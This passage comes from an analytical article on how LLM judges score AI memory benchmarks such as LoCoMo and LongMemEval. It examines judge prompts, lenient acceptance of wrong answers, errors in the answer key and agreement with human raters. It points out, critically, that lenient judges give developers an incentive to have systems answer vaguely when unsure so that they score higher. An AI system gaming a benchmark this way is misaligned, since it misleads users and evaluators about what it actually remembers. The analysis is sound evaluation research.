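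| MemoryOS | 0.553 (3) | 0.589 (3) | 0.552 (3) |
| A-Mem | 0.480 (4) | 0.512 (4) | 0.482 (4) |
| SimpleMem | 0.294 (5) | 0.298 (5) | 0.289 (5) |
| MemSkill | 0.221 (6) | 0.220 (6) | 0.127 (6) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust even though the scores vary. They are right about most of the table. The six systems form 15 pairs, and 14 of those pairs, including MAGMA and A-Mem, stay in the same order under all three prompts.

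The exception is the top two systems, Nemori and MAGMA. Nemori rises from 0.602 under the MAGMA prompt to 0.781 under its own, while MAGMA rises only from 0.670 to 0.741. Each ranks first under its own project's prompt, so we can't tell from this test which is better. Three of the survey's authors also developed MAGMA.

This is not enough to show that a project's prompt favors its own system. SimpleMem comes fifth under its own prompt and scores lower there than under the other two. MAGMA also leads under the SimpleMem prompt, which came from neither of the top two projects, but only by 0.016, or about 25 questions if the test used the usual 1,540.

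Partial credit could explain the switch without any favoritism. Take two invented systems that answer 100 questions each, and suppose a partly right answer gets 0.6 on the MAGMA scale and counts as CORRECT under the Nemori prompt:

| System | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong | MAGMA scale | Nemori rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Y | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

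Y scores higher on the first measure and X on the second, because X has far more partly right answers. Nemori's jump would fit this pattern, but averages alone can't confirm it because they don't show how many answers received partial credit.

The example also points to a weakness in the test, since the MAGMA prompt differs from the other two in its grading scale as well as its wording. All three prompts allow some incomplete or loosely matching answers, and none is as strict as the DeMem prompt, so the test gives little evidence about whether the ranking would hold under a strict standard. Without human grades, it also can't show which prompt produces the most accurate grades.

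Comparing scores from different papers is risky because their judge prompts may differ. Nemori's score changes by 18 points between two prompts with the same judge model, while LycheeMemory's lead over giving GPT-4.1 mini the whole LoCoMo conversation is 4.4 points. Both of the scores behind that lead were judged with the same prompt, but a reader who compared LycheeMemory's score with one from a paper that used a different prompt could easily see a larger gap that had nothing to do with memory.

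A prompt's effect is also hard to predict from its wording. The SimpleMem prompt lists the most tolerances, yet all six systems scored lower under it than under the Nemori prompt.

### How the Mem0 wording spread

The Mem0 prompt is easy to trace because it mentions a shell necklace from Hawaii. At least eleven papers from 2026 print a judge prompt that contains both the necklace and the rule about touching on the same topic. *D-Mem* (2026) labels its copy as Mem0's. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses the prompt to compare memory architectures, and *DimMem* (2026) and *ERSkill* (2026) print it with small changes. Bao and colleagues credit their version to both Mem0 and EverMemOS, a later memory system. *MGMem*, from November, is the most recent of the eleven.

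Some of these papers describe the standard better than others. *Cognis* (2026) calls its grading "generous" and explains that an answer on the same topic counts as correct. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes its judge as lenient about surface form, which suggests differences in phrasing or date format. But the prompt in its appendix also counts an answer as correct if it is on the same topic, which goes well beyond surface form.

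Mem0 has also influenced scores on LongMemEval, which has its own rules. Feng and Fan take their LongMemEval judge prompts from Mem0's implementation. *DeferMem* (2026) keeps LongMemEval's rules but rewords them to ask for CORRECT or WRONG, and prints them alongside the Mem0 wording. The paper therefore has one prompt that rules out partial answers and another that could allow them.

Copying a prompt makes sense because it removes one difference between new scores and old ones, but other differences remain. *Latent Personal Memory* uses GPT-5 mini as the judge, while *LycheeMemory V2* uses GPT-4o mini. For open-domain questions, Feng and Fan keep only the part of the gold answer before the first semicolon.

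A team that uses a stricter prompt cannot compare its results directly with most published LoCoMo scores, so it has to evaluate the competing systems again. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* runs every system with the same answerer and judges them all by the same rules. It cautions that its results may differ somewhat from those the systems' developers reported.

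## Which wrong answers does a judge accept?

One way to measure a judge's false accept rate is to write deliberately wrong answers and count how many the judge accepts. Penfield Labs did this for LoCoMo in *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) and reports that the judge accepted up to 63% of them. It also checked the benchmark's answer key and reports that 6.4% of the answers in it are wrong.

Penfield sells a memory system for AI agents (G2's product listing, *Penfield Memory*, describes a free trial and a Pro plan), so it may gain from doubts about its rivals' scores. But it has published its list of errors and its test scripts, so anyone can check the work.

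### Specific errors and vague answers

The audit covers the 1,540 questions that most LoCoMo scores are based on. For each question, penfieldlabs generated wrong answers that stayed close to the topic. GPT-4o mini then judged them with the configuration and prompts used in published evaluations.

The judge accepted 62.81% of the vague wrong answers and 10.61% of those with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. The vague answers identified the right topic but left out every detail the question asked for. If the question is when Caroline went to the support group, "she went to one fairly recently" is a vague answer, and "8 May 2023" is a specific error.

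The "up to 63%" in the post's headline is accurate. In *Proposal*, a later plan for a new benchmark, Penfield drops the "up to" and says the judge accepts 63% of intentionally wrong answers, but the rate for wrong names and dates is about a sixth of that.

### Was it the prompt or the model?

The judge's generous same-topic rule allows vague answers, as long as they are on the right topic. The 62.81% acceptance rate for vague answers may therefore show a flaw in the instruction more than in GPT-4o mini. The judge was stricter than the rule required, since it rejected 37% of the vague answers and 89% of the specific errors, even though both kinds were on topic.

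Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with a strict prompt or a newer judge. A cheap way to do this would be to give the same wrong answers to GPT-4o mini and a current model, each with the generous prompt and a strict one. Comparing the four acceptance rates would show how much the acceptance of wrong answers depends on the prompt and how much on the model.

Other research suggests that both the prompt and the model matter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges that classify answers by accuracy. Their leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although overall accuracy was similar. But on ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time, while two that differed only in the prompt's level of detail disagreed 17.5% of the time. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*,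 strict two-way judges also rejected most of the deliberately vague answers, though that test used academic questions.

*LazyMem* (2026), which introduces a memory system of the same name, comes closest to testing a newer judge on LoCoMo. Three expert annotators checked all 3,768 verdicts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave on 12 methods' answers to 314 LoCoMo questions. They found that the judge had accepted one wrong answer and rejected 293 correct ones. The corrected scores imply that nearly 1,300 of the answers were wrong, so the false accept rate was below 0.1% and the false reject rate was about 12%.

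That is almost the opposite of the audit's result, but the two tests differed. Here the wrong answers came from real systems and weren't written to be vague. The annotators could also see the judge's decision, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. It is unclear which prompt the judge used. *LazyMem* says it took the official judge prompts released with the original papers, but LoCoMo has no official judge. The judge's grading doesn't seem generous, since it rejected answers such as "3" when the gold answer was "3 weddings", or the reverse.

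The same judge was less strict on LongMemEval, where it accepted 16 of 317 wrong answers (5%). Some of these named the right entity but gave the wrong length of time.

A project can also build a small test of this kind into every evaluation. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) usually gave a GPT-4o judge 12 right and 12 wrong control answers in each LongMemEval scoring run. The judge graded every control correctly in the original runs. Such controls can catch a broken judge, but 12 wrong answers are too few to measure a modest error rate. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in ten would still reject all 12 in about 28% of runs. The controls also need to include vague answers, because a judge may accept these even if it catches wrong names.

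Penfield proposes that before any new benchmark launches, its judge should reject more than 95% of intentionally wrong answers. GPT-4o mini with the generous prompt would fail that test even on specific errors.

### How vague failures change a score

If a judge never rejects a right answer, its score follows a simple formula:

judged accuracy = share right + (share wrong × false accept rate)

A system that answers 70% of the questions correctly scores 70 + 30 × 0.6281, or about 89%, if all its wrong answers are vague. If they are all specific, it scores 70 + 30 × 0.1061, or about 73%. The scores differ by about 16 points, even though the system answers the same share of questions correctly in both cases.

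| Answers the system knows | Score if failures are specific | Score if failures are vague |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 55.3% | 81.4% |
| 70% | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| 80% | 82.1% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 96.3% |

A system that gives specific wrong answers when it does not know would have to know about 87.5% of the answers to score as high as one that knows 70% and answers the rest vaguely. Developers therefore have a reason to make the answerer say something general when it is unsure, which does not help a user who needs the date of an appointment.

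penfieldlabs argues that vague answers are what weak retrieval produces: the system finds the right conversation but extracts nothing specific from it. That can happen, but many real failures look different. Among the examples in *LazyMem*, one system could not find a malfunction in a phone's navigation and reported a self-checkout malfunction instead. Several others gave the date of a message instead of the date of the event it described. These are specific errors. An answerer told to reply in five or six words will probably make more of them, while one told never to say "not mentioned" may be vague more often. The audit doesn't measure how common each kind is in real output, so its 62.81% can't serve as the false accept rate of a published evaluation.

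The post also overstates the problem when it claims that score differences below 63% are "not interpretable" with a judge this lenient. If two systems give only vague wrong answers, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to about 7, but the better system still leads. The ranking could be wrong when one system tends to give vague wrong answers and the other tends to give specific ones.

### Errors that judges accept in practice

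When people compare judges' verdicts on ordinary answers with their own, the wrong answers they find the judge accepting are mostly near misses. For *REMem* (2026), human evaluators graded 100 LoCoMo answers and marked 29 wrong. The judge accepted five of those (17%), which had incomplete lists or mistakes in reasoning about time. The sample is small, but 17% falls between the audit's two figures, as expected if real errors are a mixture.

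Similar cases occur with other judges. In *A-TMA* (2026), the judge and the human annotator disagreed mainly about relative dates and about answers that named the main entity but omitted a required qualifier. In *EvalMem* (2026), some of the disputed answers included the correct value along with outdated details. Others hedged on an unanswerable question but still gave a guess.

Some of the wrong answers that judges accept are not close to correct. *RUMBA* (2026), a memory benchmark in Russian, manually reviews the errors DeepSeek-R1 made as a judge. The judge marked a wrong answer correct in 21 cases, and in 11 more it treated a wrong answer as a correct one with too much information. *RUMBA* concludes that the judge sometimes misjudges whether an answer keeps the key meaning of the gold answer.

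In an example from *Synthius-Mem* (2026), the question is what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the gold answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system replied that she had been in a serious car accident on a family road trip to the Grand Canyon. *Synthius-Mem* treats the reply as correct and cites it as a case where F1 is unfair, because both texts describe the same injury in its view. But the gold answer doesn't mention a car or a trip, and the reply doesn't mention pottery. The two texts alone don't give a judge enough information to match them to the same event.

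Invented details are also hard to catch without the conversation. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) had GPT-5.5 grade LoCoMo answers against the gold answer alone, then again with the full conversation. For the memory system Zep, 108 answers that passed the first time failed the second. In a blinded review of 30 such answers, 27 were right on the main point, but 25 added something the conversation doesn't support, most often an exact date where the speaker had only said "last week" or "last year". Whether such an answer should fail depends on the grading standard, and Yadav's second set of instructions was strict about unsupported details.

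### Errors in the answer key

A judge that compares an answer with a wrong gold answer can make the wrong decision even if it compares them perfectly. penfieldlabs lists 99 gold answers, out of 1,540, with errors serious enough to affect scores. Some are plain mistakes, while others depend on information that no memory system receives:

- The gold answer to one question is "Ferrari 488 GTB". The speaker only says "this beauty", and the caption of the attached image says "a red sports car". The model name comes from a hidden field with the search terms for a stock photo.
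- A speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the date in the answer key is a Sunday.
- In 24 questions, the benchmark attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

These errors in the answer key penalize accurate systems. If the key's date is off by a day, a system has to make the same mistake to match it. If a question attributes Melanie's action to Caroline, a system that confuses the two speakers has the advantage.

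The *LazyMem* annotators found wrong gold answers for 19 of their 314 questions, or 6.1%, which is very close to the audit's 6.4%. The errors included wrong subjects, wrong dates and claims about time that the conversation doesn't support. This gives the audit's error rate some independent support, although nobody has published a question-by-question comparison of the two lists of errors.

Before the audit, *Mnemosyne* (2025) had already called some gold answers "highly inaccurate" and recommended that a panel of people recheck the whole dataset. Its example is the question "What might John's degree be in?", which has the gold answer "Political science, Public administration, Public affairs". This evidence is weaker because it comes from a review of answers that Mnemosyne's own system had lost points for. The word "might" in the question also leaves room for reasonable disagreement.

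The LoCoMo team does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. One response came from markmhendrickson, the developer of WRIT, a benchmark that tests whether stored memories stay intact. He called the problems real and accepted Penfield's figures without rechecking them, so his reply adds no new evidence.

LongMemEval's answer key has some doubtful entries too. Chanhnourack lists eight, and considers one a clear defect and the other seven borderline. He chose them from questions that one answerer had failed, so eight out of 500 isn't an estimate of the error rate.

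Wrong gold answers affect absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. Suppose a strict judge gives no credit on 6.4% of the questions, however the systems answer. If those questions are otherwise typical, a system that answers 90% of all questions correctly scores about 84%, and one that answers 60% correctly scores about 56%. The gap falls from 30 points to 28. The errors could change a ranking if they favored one system, for example one that had access to the hidden image search terms.

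### Can a score be higher than 93.6%?

If 99 gold answers are wrong, the remaining 1,441 make up 93.6% of the total. penfieldlabs calls this the approximate theoretical maximum for a perfect system, which would make any higher score impossible.

That is only true if the judge rejects every right answer that conflicts with a wrong gold answer, and a lenient judge may not. When the gold answer is a Ferrari 488 GTB and the right answer is "a red sports car", a judge with the generous prompt could easily accept the right answer as a vaguer description of the same car. The same judge should reject the correct Saturday when the gold answer is a Sunday, but the SimpleMem prompt allows dates to be off by a day or two.

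If the judge accepted right answers to the 99 faulty questions as often as it accepted specific errors in the audit, a perfect system would average 94.3%. If it accepted them as often as it accepted vague answers, the average would be 97.6%. The true acceptance rate could be different, because nobody has tested right answers against these wrong gold answers.

Imperfect systems can also score above 93.6%. They can match a wrong gold answer by making the same mistake, or gain points when the judge accepts their wrong answers to other questions. If the judge accepted vague answers at the rate found in the audit, a system that matched 83% of the gold answers and was vague on the rest would score about 93.7%.

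*Synthius-Mem* reports 94.4% on LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. If that score covers the same 1,540 questions and the audit's list is right, the judge must have accepted at least a dozen answers to questions whose gold answers are wrong. This is a good reason to look at those verdicts, but it doesn't show that anyone miscalculated or cheated.

In *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system*, Penfield also used the ceiling against MemPalace, an open-source memory project whose launch post claimed 100% on LoCoMo. The article calls a perfect score "mathematically excluded", but its own account suggests that the 100% is a retrieval score, which measures whether the system found the session with the evidence. That score doesn't depend on the wording of the gold answer, so most errors in the answer key can't limit it. The article's better objection is that MemPalace retrieved up to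 50 sessions from conversations that have at most 32, so it could hardly miss the right one.

The ceiling also no longer applies if the judge can overrule the gold answer. Yadav had GPT-5.5 judge his own system's LoCoMo answers with access to the full conversation. It accepted 211 of the 335 answers that had failed against the gold answer alone and rejected 16 that had passed, which raised the score from 78.25% to 90.91%. The 211 are more than twice the number of errors the audit found, but they are not a count of wrong gold answers. Yadav, who has a commercial interest in the system, notes that some of the newly accepted answers were still incomplete, such as lists with most but not all of the items.

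## What should the judge be shown?

GPT-5.5 could overrule LoCoMo's gold answers only because Yadav had included the whole conversation in its input. Most judges in memory benchmarks see only the question, the gold answer and the response. *Memory-R2* (2026), which trains language models to manage their own memory, uses such a judge. Some designs also show the judge the text that the memory system retrieved, or the part of the conversation that contains the evidence, which changes what a CORRECT verdict means.

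### One outdated answer, five arrangements

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that their commute takes 30 minutes, and in June, after their office moves, that it now takes 45. Later the user asks how long the commute is. The memory system retrieves only the March message, and the answerer replies "30 minutes". The gold answer is 45 minutes.

| What the judge sees besides the response | Likely verdict | What the verdict measures |
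|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | Wrong: 30 is not 45 | Agreement with the answer key |
| Question and gold answer | Wrong | Agreement with the answer key on the point the user asked about |
| Question and retrieved text | Correct: the March message says 30 | Faithfulness to the retrieved text |
| Question and both evidence messages | Wrong, if the judge notices that June replaces March | Correctness according to the conversation |
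| Question and whole history | Wrong, if the judge finds both messages | The same, but the judge has to search |

A judge can reject "30 minutes" using the gold answer alone, but it often needs the question too, which adds a few tokens to the prompt. If the answerer says "45 minutes by train, 30 by car", only the question shows which journey the user meant.

### An answer can be faithful and wrong

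A judge that sees only the question and the retrieved text can check whether the response follows from what the answerer read. "30 minutes" does follow from the March message, so the judge is right about faithfulness. But the memory system failed to retrieve the June message, so neither the answerer nor the judge saw it, and both made the same mistake. A stronger judge model wouldn't help, since nothing in the March message shows that the office later moved.

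Giving the judge the gold answer as well mostly solves this, but the judge then has two texts that conflict about the commute. It might treat the gold answer as outdated, so the prompt has to specify which text takes priority.

The training method in *LazyMem* shows how much faithfulness can differ from correctness. A small model shortens retrieved messages, and a judge scores each result from 0 to 2, separately, on faithfulness to the original (f) and usefulness in answering the question (u). The quality score is (f + u) / 4, or zero if f is zero. Shortening the March message to "the commute takes 30 minutes" gets 2 for faithfulness and probably 2 for usefulness, for a perfect score of 1. Changing the time to "45 minutes" makes the quality score zero, although 45 is the right answer. This scoring makes sense for training a model not to distort its sources, but it would be a poor measure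 of whether a system remembers the commute.

In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) show the judge the question, the gold answer and the final answer, but not the retrieved evidence, the search steps or the number of searches. They study what happens to memory systems as irrelevant sessions pile up, and they want to keep the correctness of an answer separate from the effort of finding it. A script counts the searches from the logs.

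The two measures rank the memory systems LiCoMemory and HippoRAG differently. With 400 irrelevant sessions added and Qwen3-8B as the answerer, LiCoMemory got 63.10% of LongMemEval questions right and HippoRAG got 58.15%. When only right answers found within two searches counted, LiCoMemory fell to 52.20% and HippoRAG stayed at 58.15%. A judge that could see LiCoMemory's long searches might have marked down some of its right answers, and the accuracy score would then have partly reflected search length.

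*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* also bases the verdict on the reference answer and the response, not on retrieval. It measures retrieval separately, as the share of the annotated evidence that each method finds. DeMem found 83% of the evidence on LoCoMo, compared with 66% for retrieval based on similarity of description.

### What a judge can miss without the extra text

Now suppose the system retrieves only the March message, but the answerer says "45 minutes". A judge with the gold answer accepts this. Only someone who sees the retrieved text can tell that the answer didn't come from it and was probably a lucky guess.

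Goel and colleagues also ran their benchmarks with no memory system, and the results can be used to estimate how common such guesses are. On LongMemEval, the answerer passed 34 of the 500 questions, but 30 of those were abstention questions, for which "I don't know" is correct, so it passed only 4 of the 470 answerable questions. On LoCoMo it passed 11 of 1,540, nine of them open-domain. Lucky guesses therefore seem rare when the gold answer is a specific fact, although an answerer with some related text may guess more often.

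On BEAM's questions about following a user's preferences, by contrast, the answerer passed between 78% and 83% with no memory, depending on the length of the conversation. Sensible generic advice is apparently often enough to pass. A pass on these questions is therefore weak evidence of memory, and a run without memory is a simple way to discover that.

The retrieved text also helps explain failures. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked separately whether the retrieved text contained enough evidence for the gold answer and whether the response was right. Across LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two other benchmarks, the system lacked the evidence and answered wrongly in 47.4% to 66.1% of cases. It had the evidence but still answered wrongly in only 5.8% to 13.7%. The first kind of failure points to the memory system and the second to the answerer.

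Showing the judge more would also help it catch unsupported details, like those Yadav's second round of grading caught. The benchmark *RECON* (2026) instructs its judges to accept "additional correct detail" and to reject any factual error, but they see only the question, the expected answer and the response. If the response is "45 minutes, since the office moved to Leeds", the judges cannot check the added detail about Leeds.

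A judge that sees the conversation can also recognize a right answer when the gold answer is wrong. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same kind of error as one on Penfield's list. Melanie says she ran a charity race on a Saturday, but the gold answer is a Sunday. Two human graders followed the gold answer and marked the reply "Saturday" wrong, while the judge cited the conversation and marked it correct. The paper's printed prompt for temporal questions has no place for evidence, so the judge must have received Melanie's message some other way, perhaps through the prompt for another question type.

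### What current benchmarks supply

How much a judge needs besides the gold answer depends partly on where that answer came from. *RECON* derives its gold answers from a structured outline by fixed rules, so there is less reason to doubt them. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulates 50 characters over 15 days and uses a language model to generate the gold answers for factual questions. Its judge treats the source transcript as the truth and the gold answer only as a hint.

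Goel and colleagues give their LoCoMo judge the messages that contain the evidence because the gold answer "may be wrong or oversimplified". The judge may use this evidence to accept an answer but not to reject one. The rule can therefore prevent false rejects but not false accepts, so if it works as intended, it can only raise a score.

This rule could lead the judge to accept outdated answers. If the evidence contained both commute messages, for example, the one from March would support "30 minutes". The same prompt allows durations to differ by up to 50%, so 30 minutes would probably pass for 45 anyway. LoCoMo has no question type devoted to updated facts, so the problem may be uncommon there, but the prompt would be a bad one to reuse for LongMemEval. The LongMemEval judge that Goel and colleagues use receives no evidence.

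STALE, a benchmark about outdated information, gives its judge the old fact, the new fact and an explanation of why the new one replaces the old. A user whose commute has gone from 30 to 45 minutes might ask when to leave for a nine o'clock meeting. No single gold answer covers every good reply, but a judge that has been told about the change can reject "leave at 8:30". *Locomo-Plus* takes a similar approach to remarks that depend on something the user said long before. These have no single right reply, so the judge checks whether the response takes the earlier statement into account.

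*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents that look up information in digital models of buildings, uses one judge for the answer and another for memory. Both receive the question, the gold answer, the response and the project information from earlier sessions. Only the memory judge receives the text the system retrieved. This seems the best arrangement for diagnosis, because the retrieved text can't influence the verdict on the answer.

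| Judge | Gold answer | Evidence from the history | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-R2*, *RECON*, Shao and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Locomo-Plus*, factual questions | Yes | Yes, except for temporal questions | No |
| Goel and colleagues, LoCoMo | Yes | Yes, but only to accept answers | No |
| Goel and colleagues, STALE | Old and new facts instead | Summarized in those facts | No |
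| *MemArena* | As a hint | Yes, as the truth | No |
| *IFCMemoryBench*, answer judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| *IFCMemoryBench*, memory judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A written description doesn't always make clear what the judge was shown. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in agent tasks, states that its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer. But the printed prompt also has a slot for context, and it is unclear whether that slot was left empty. Publishing one complete input, exactly as the judge received it, would resolve this.

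### The cost of a longer input

Showing the judge the whole history can make it read several hundred times as much text. The table assumes 500 questions and a basic prompt of about 300 tokens. The figures for the evidence sessions and the longest history are averages from Shao and colleagues.

| Main text the judge reads | Tokens per question | Tokens for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question, gold answer and response | 300 | 150,000 |
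| Evidence sessions | 4,200 | 2.1 million |
| Standard LongMemEval history | 115,000 | 57.5 million |
| Longest history in the scaling test | 1.03 million | 515 million |

Some providers charge less for text that a model has already read. This discount helps with LoCoMo, where about 150 scored questions share each conversation, but not with LongMemEval, where every question has its own history. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the scaling test, can't read a million tokens at once.

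A judge may also overlook things in a long text. When Goel and colleagues put the history directly into the answerer's input, the answerer got about 94% of LoCoMo questions right but only 51% of LongMemEval questions, whose histories are more than four times as long. The LoCoMo judge was also more lenient, so length may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues varied the length of the dialogue, using 100 cases for each kind of memory. Recall of simple facts held up as the dialogue grew, but recall of events spread over time steadily declined.

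Both results come from answering questions. Judging should be easier because the judge knows which claim to look for. It can confirm "45 minutes" by finding one message. But it must find the June message too before it can reject "30 minutes", and it must establish that no message mentions the detail about Leeds before it can reject that. A judge that stops at the first matching passage will make the same mistake as the answerer, even with the full history.

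The evidence sessions are a reasonable compromise because they are short enough to read closely and don't depend on what the system retrieved. But the benchmark's annotations determine which sessions the judge sees, and if they list only the March message, the judge has no more information than the answerer had.

### How much does a good reference help?

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied the judge's inputs while keeping the test items the same. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepted and the share of wrong answers it caught. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

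| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither source text nor reference answer | 0.645 |
| Source text | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

Adding the reference to the source text raised the judge's accuracy by 0.051, to about 0.90, which was no better than with the reference alone. With only the reference, the judge rejected 4.4% of right answers, which implies that it accepted about 12% of wrong ones. According to the study, the rejection rate was low partly because right answers in the test repeated the reference. Real answers in a memory benchmark are often worded differently, so the reference would probably help less.

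The same study found that a reference can hurt when many outputs are acceptable. In a test on 310 summaries, a judge with a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047) but not under another (p = 0.133), so the evidence is weak. The finding fits LongMemEval's choice of a rubric for preference questions, where a single reference answer would unfairly exclude others. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, adding a rubric raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge still scored the work higher than the human graders did.

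Judges tend to rate generously when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation.

A reference answer can make up for what the judge doesn't know. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that a model could accurately grade answers to questions it had answered wrongly, as long as it had the reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026) tested how the quality of the reference affects grading by comparing judges' grades with human correctness labels, on questions that included difficult ones on finance and accounting. A weaker judge with human-written references agreed with people better than a stronger judge with model-written references.

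That finding matters even more for memory benchmarks. A strong judge may have enough accounting knowledge to detect a bad reference answer, but it has no way to check how long a fictional user's commute takes. Spending money on checking the answer key may therefore improve the verdicts more than spending it on a better judge.

### Leaving out the system's name

The full judge prompt that Shao and colleagues print contains the question, the two answers and the grading rules, but not the name of the memory system. If the prompt showed that a response came from a famous product, or from the team running the test, the judge might grade a borderline answer more leniently. The judge can compare an answer of 30 with one of 45 without the name, so omitting it removes nothing the judge needs.

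Even when the name is hidden, other clues can identify a system. An answerer may write "according to my memory graph". Retrieved text is even more revealing, because some systems return short extracted facts with timestamps while others return raw dialogue. A team that shows its judge retrieved text can first put every system's output into the same plain format, but a summary will still look different from a transcript. Hiding the name also does little to stop a judge from favouring answers that resemble its own.

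## How closely do judges agree with human raters?

Researchers test a judge by having people grade some of the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. The agreement rate is usually above 90%, but it depends on how many of the answers were correct, and it doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

### Six checks

LongMemEval, *REMem*, *AMA-Bench* and *Locomo-Plus* all compare the judge with human raters, as do two newer benchmarks. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, Memora, which simulates a user's conversations with an assistant over weeks or months. Its judges answer one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a response reflects the user's current taste in films or whether it still relies on an outdated one.

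*StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that follow a person's day through transcribed speech and descriptions of wearable-camera footage. For each test, the judge decides up to four things: whether the system stored a piece of evidence, used it in a first task, took in the user's correction if there was one, and reused what it had learned in a later task.

| Check | Judge | What people graded | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
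|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | GPT-4o | 420 answers | 97.6% | – |
| *REMem* | A model with the Mem0 prompt | 100 LoCoMo answers | 93% | 0.82 |
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | 300 answers | 92.7% | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues, *Locomo-Plus* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers graded by two annotators | Scores of 0.80 and 0.82 | – |
| Uddin and colleagues, Memora | GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by majority vote | Single yes-or-no points | 88.3% | At most about 0.77 |
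| Liu and colleagues, StreamMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 tests from each of eight systems | 91.7% to 96.1% | 0.61 to 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance. Only the StreamMemBench kappas are published. The others are calculated from published counts or percentages, and a dash means the summary figures are not enough to calculate kappa.

### Where LongMemEval's judge went wrong

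LongMemEval's makers took 30 questions of each type and collected answers from two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both models had the history in their input. Here is how often the judge's verdict was right, according to human experts:

| Question type | GPT-4o's answers | Llama 3.1 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Single-session, assistant | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
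| Single-session, preference | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Multi-session | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Knowledge update | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Temporal reasoning | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Abstention | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Total | 206 of 210 | 204 of 210 |

The judge made eight of its ten errors on preference and abstention questions, where many different replies can be right. On the other five question types, it was right 298 times out of 300. Preference and abstention questions each make up about 6% of the benchmark but a seventh of this sample, so agreement would probably be slightly higher in a sample with the benchmark's mix of questions.

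This is the best result of the six, which is unsurprising because experts wrote the judge's instructions and these include special rules for several kinds of question. The makers also describe the sample as a way to ensure that the prompt keeps the judge's verdicts in line with those of experts, so they may have adjusted the wording after seeing the sample's answers. If they did, the judge would do a little worse on new answers.

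The table doesn't show how many of the 420 answers were wrong, or whether the judge's ten errors were false accepts or false rejects. If all ten were false accepts, the false accept rate would be 5% with 200 wrong answers and 20% with 50, but agreement would be 97.6% in both cases.

### Cohen's kappa, step by step

*REMem* compared its judge with human evaluation on 100 randomly chosen LoCoMo answers. Human evaluation marked 71 correct and the judge marked 74 correct. They disagreed on seven answers; the judge accepted five of these and rejected two.

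| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 69 | 5 | 74 |
| Judge: wrong | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The raw agreement is 69 + 24, or 93%, but some of that would occur by chance. If the judge marked 74 answers correct at random, it and the human would both mark an answer correct 0.74 × 0.71 = 52.5% of the time and both mark it wrong 0.26 × 0.29 = 7.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 60%.

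Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, that is (0.93 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.82. A judge that always matched the human would score 1, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.

In the same sample, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, compared with 0.55 for F1 and 0.42 for BLEU-1, which both measure word overlap. The comparison is a little unfair to the overlap measures, because a score on a sliding scale can rarely correlate perfectly with yes-or-no grades. Still, the gap is large and, like the examples with Caroline's support group, suggests that a judge is better than word overlap.

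Despite the high kappa of 0.82, the judge accepted 5 of the 29 wrong answers (17%). It rejected only 2 of the 71 correct answers (3%), both because it failed to recognize a valid paraphrase.

Some of the five false accepts, such as those of incomplete lists, may be due more to the generous Mem0 prompt than to the model. A judge that accepts "his mother" for "Mother and sister" may be following its instructions correctly while the human applies a stricter standard. An agreement figure therefore measures how closely a model and prompt together match one standard of correctness.

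### Similar kappas, different errors

For *AMA-Bench*, at least two annotators independently graded each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, 50 from each kind of agent task. A third annotator settled disagreements. The judge agreed with the annotators on 278 answers, accepting 190 and rejecting 88. It accepted 7 answers that the annotators rejected and rejected 15 that they accepted.

The *LazyMem* check of 3,768 verdicts, in which annotators found one false accept and 293 false rejects, makes a useful third case:

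| | *REMem* | *AMA-Bench* | *LazyMem*, on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
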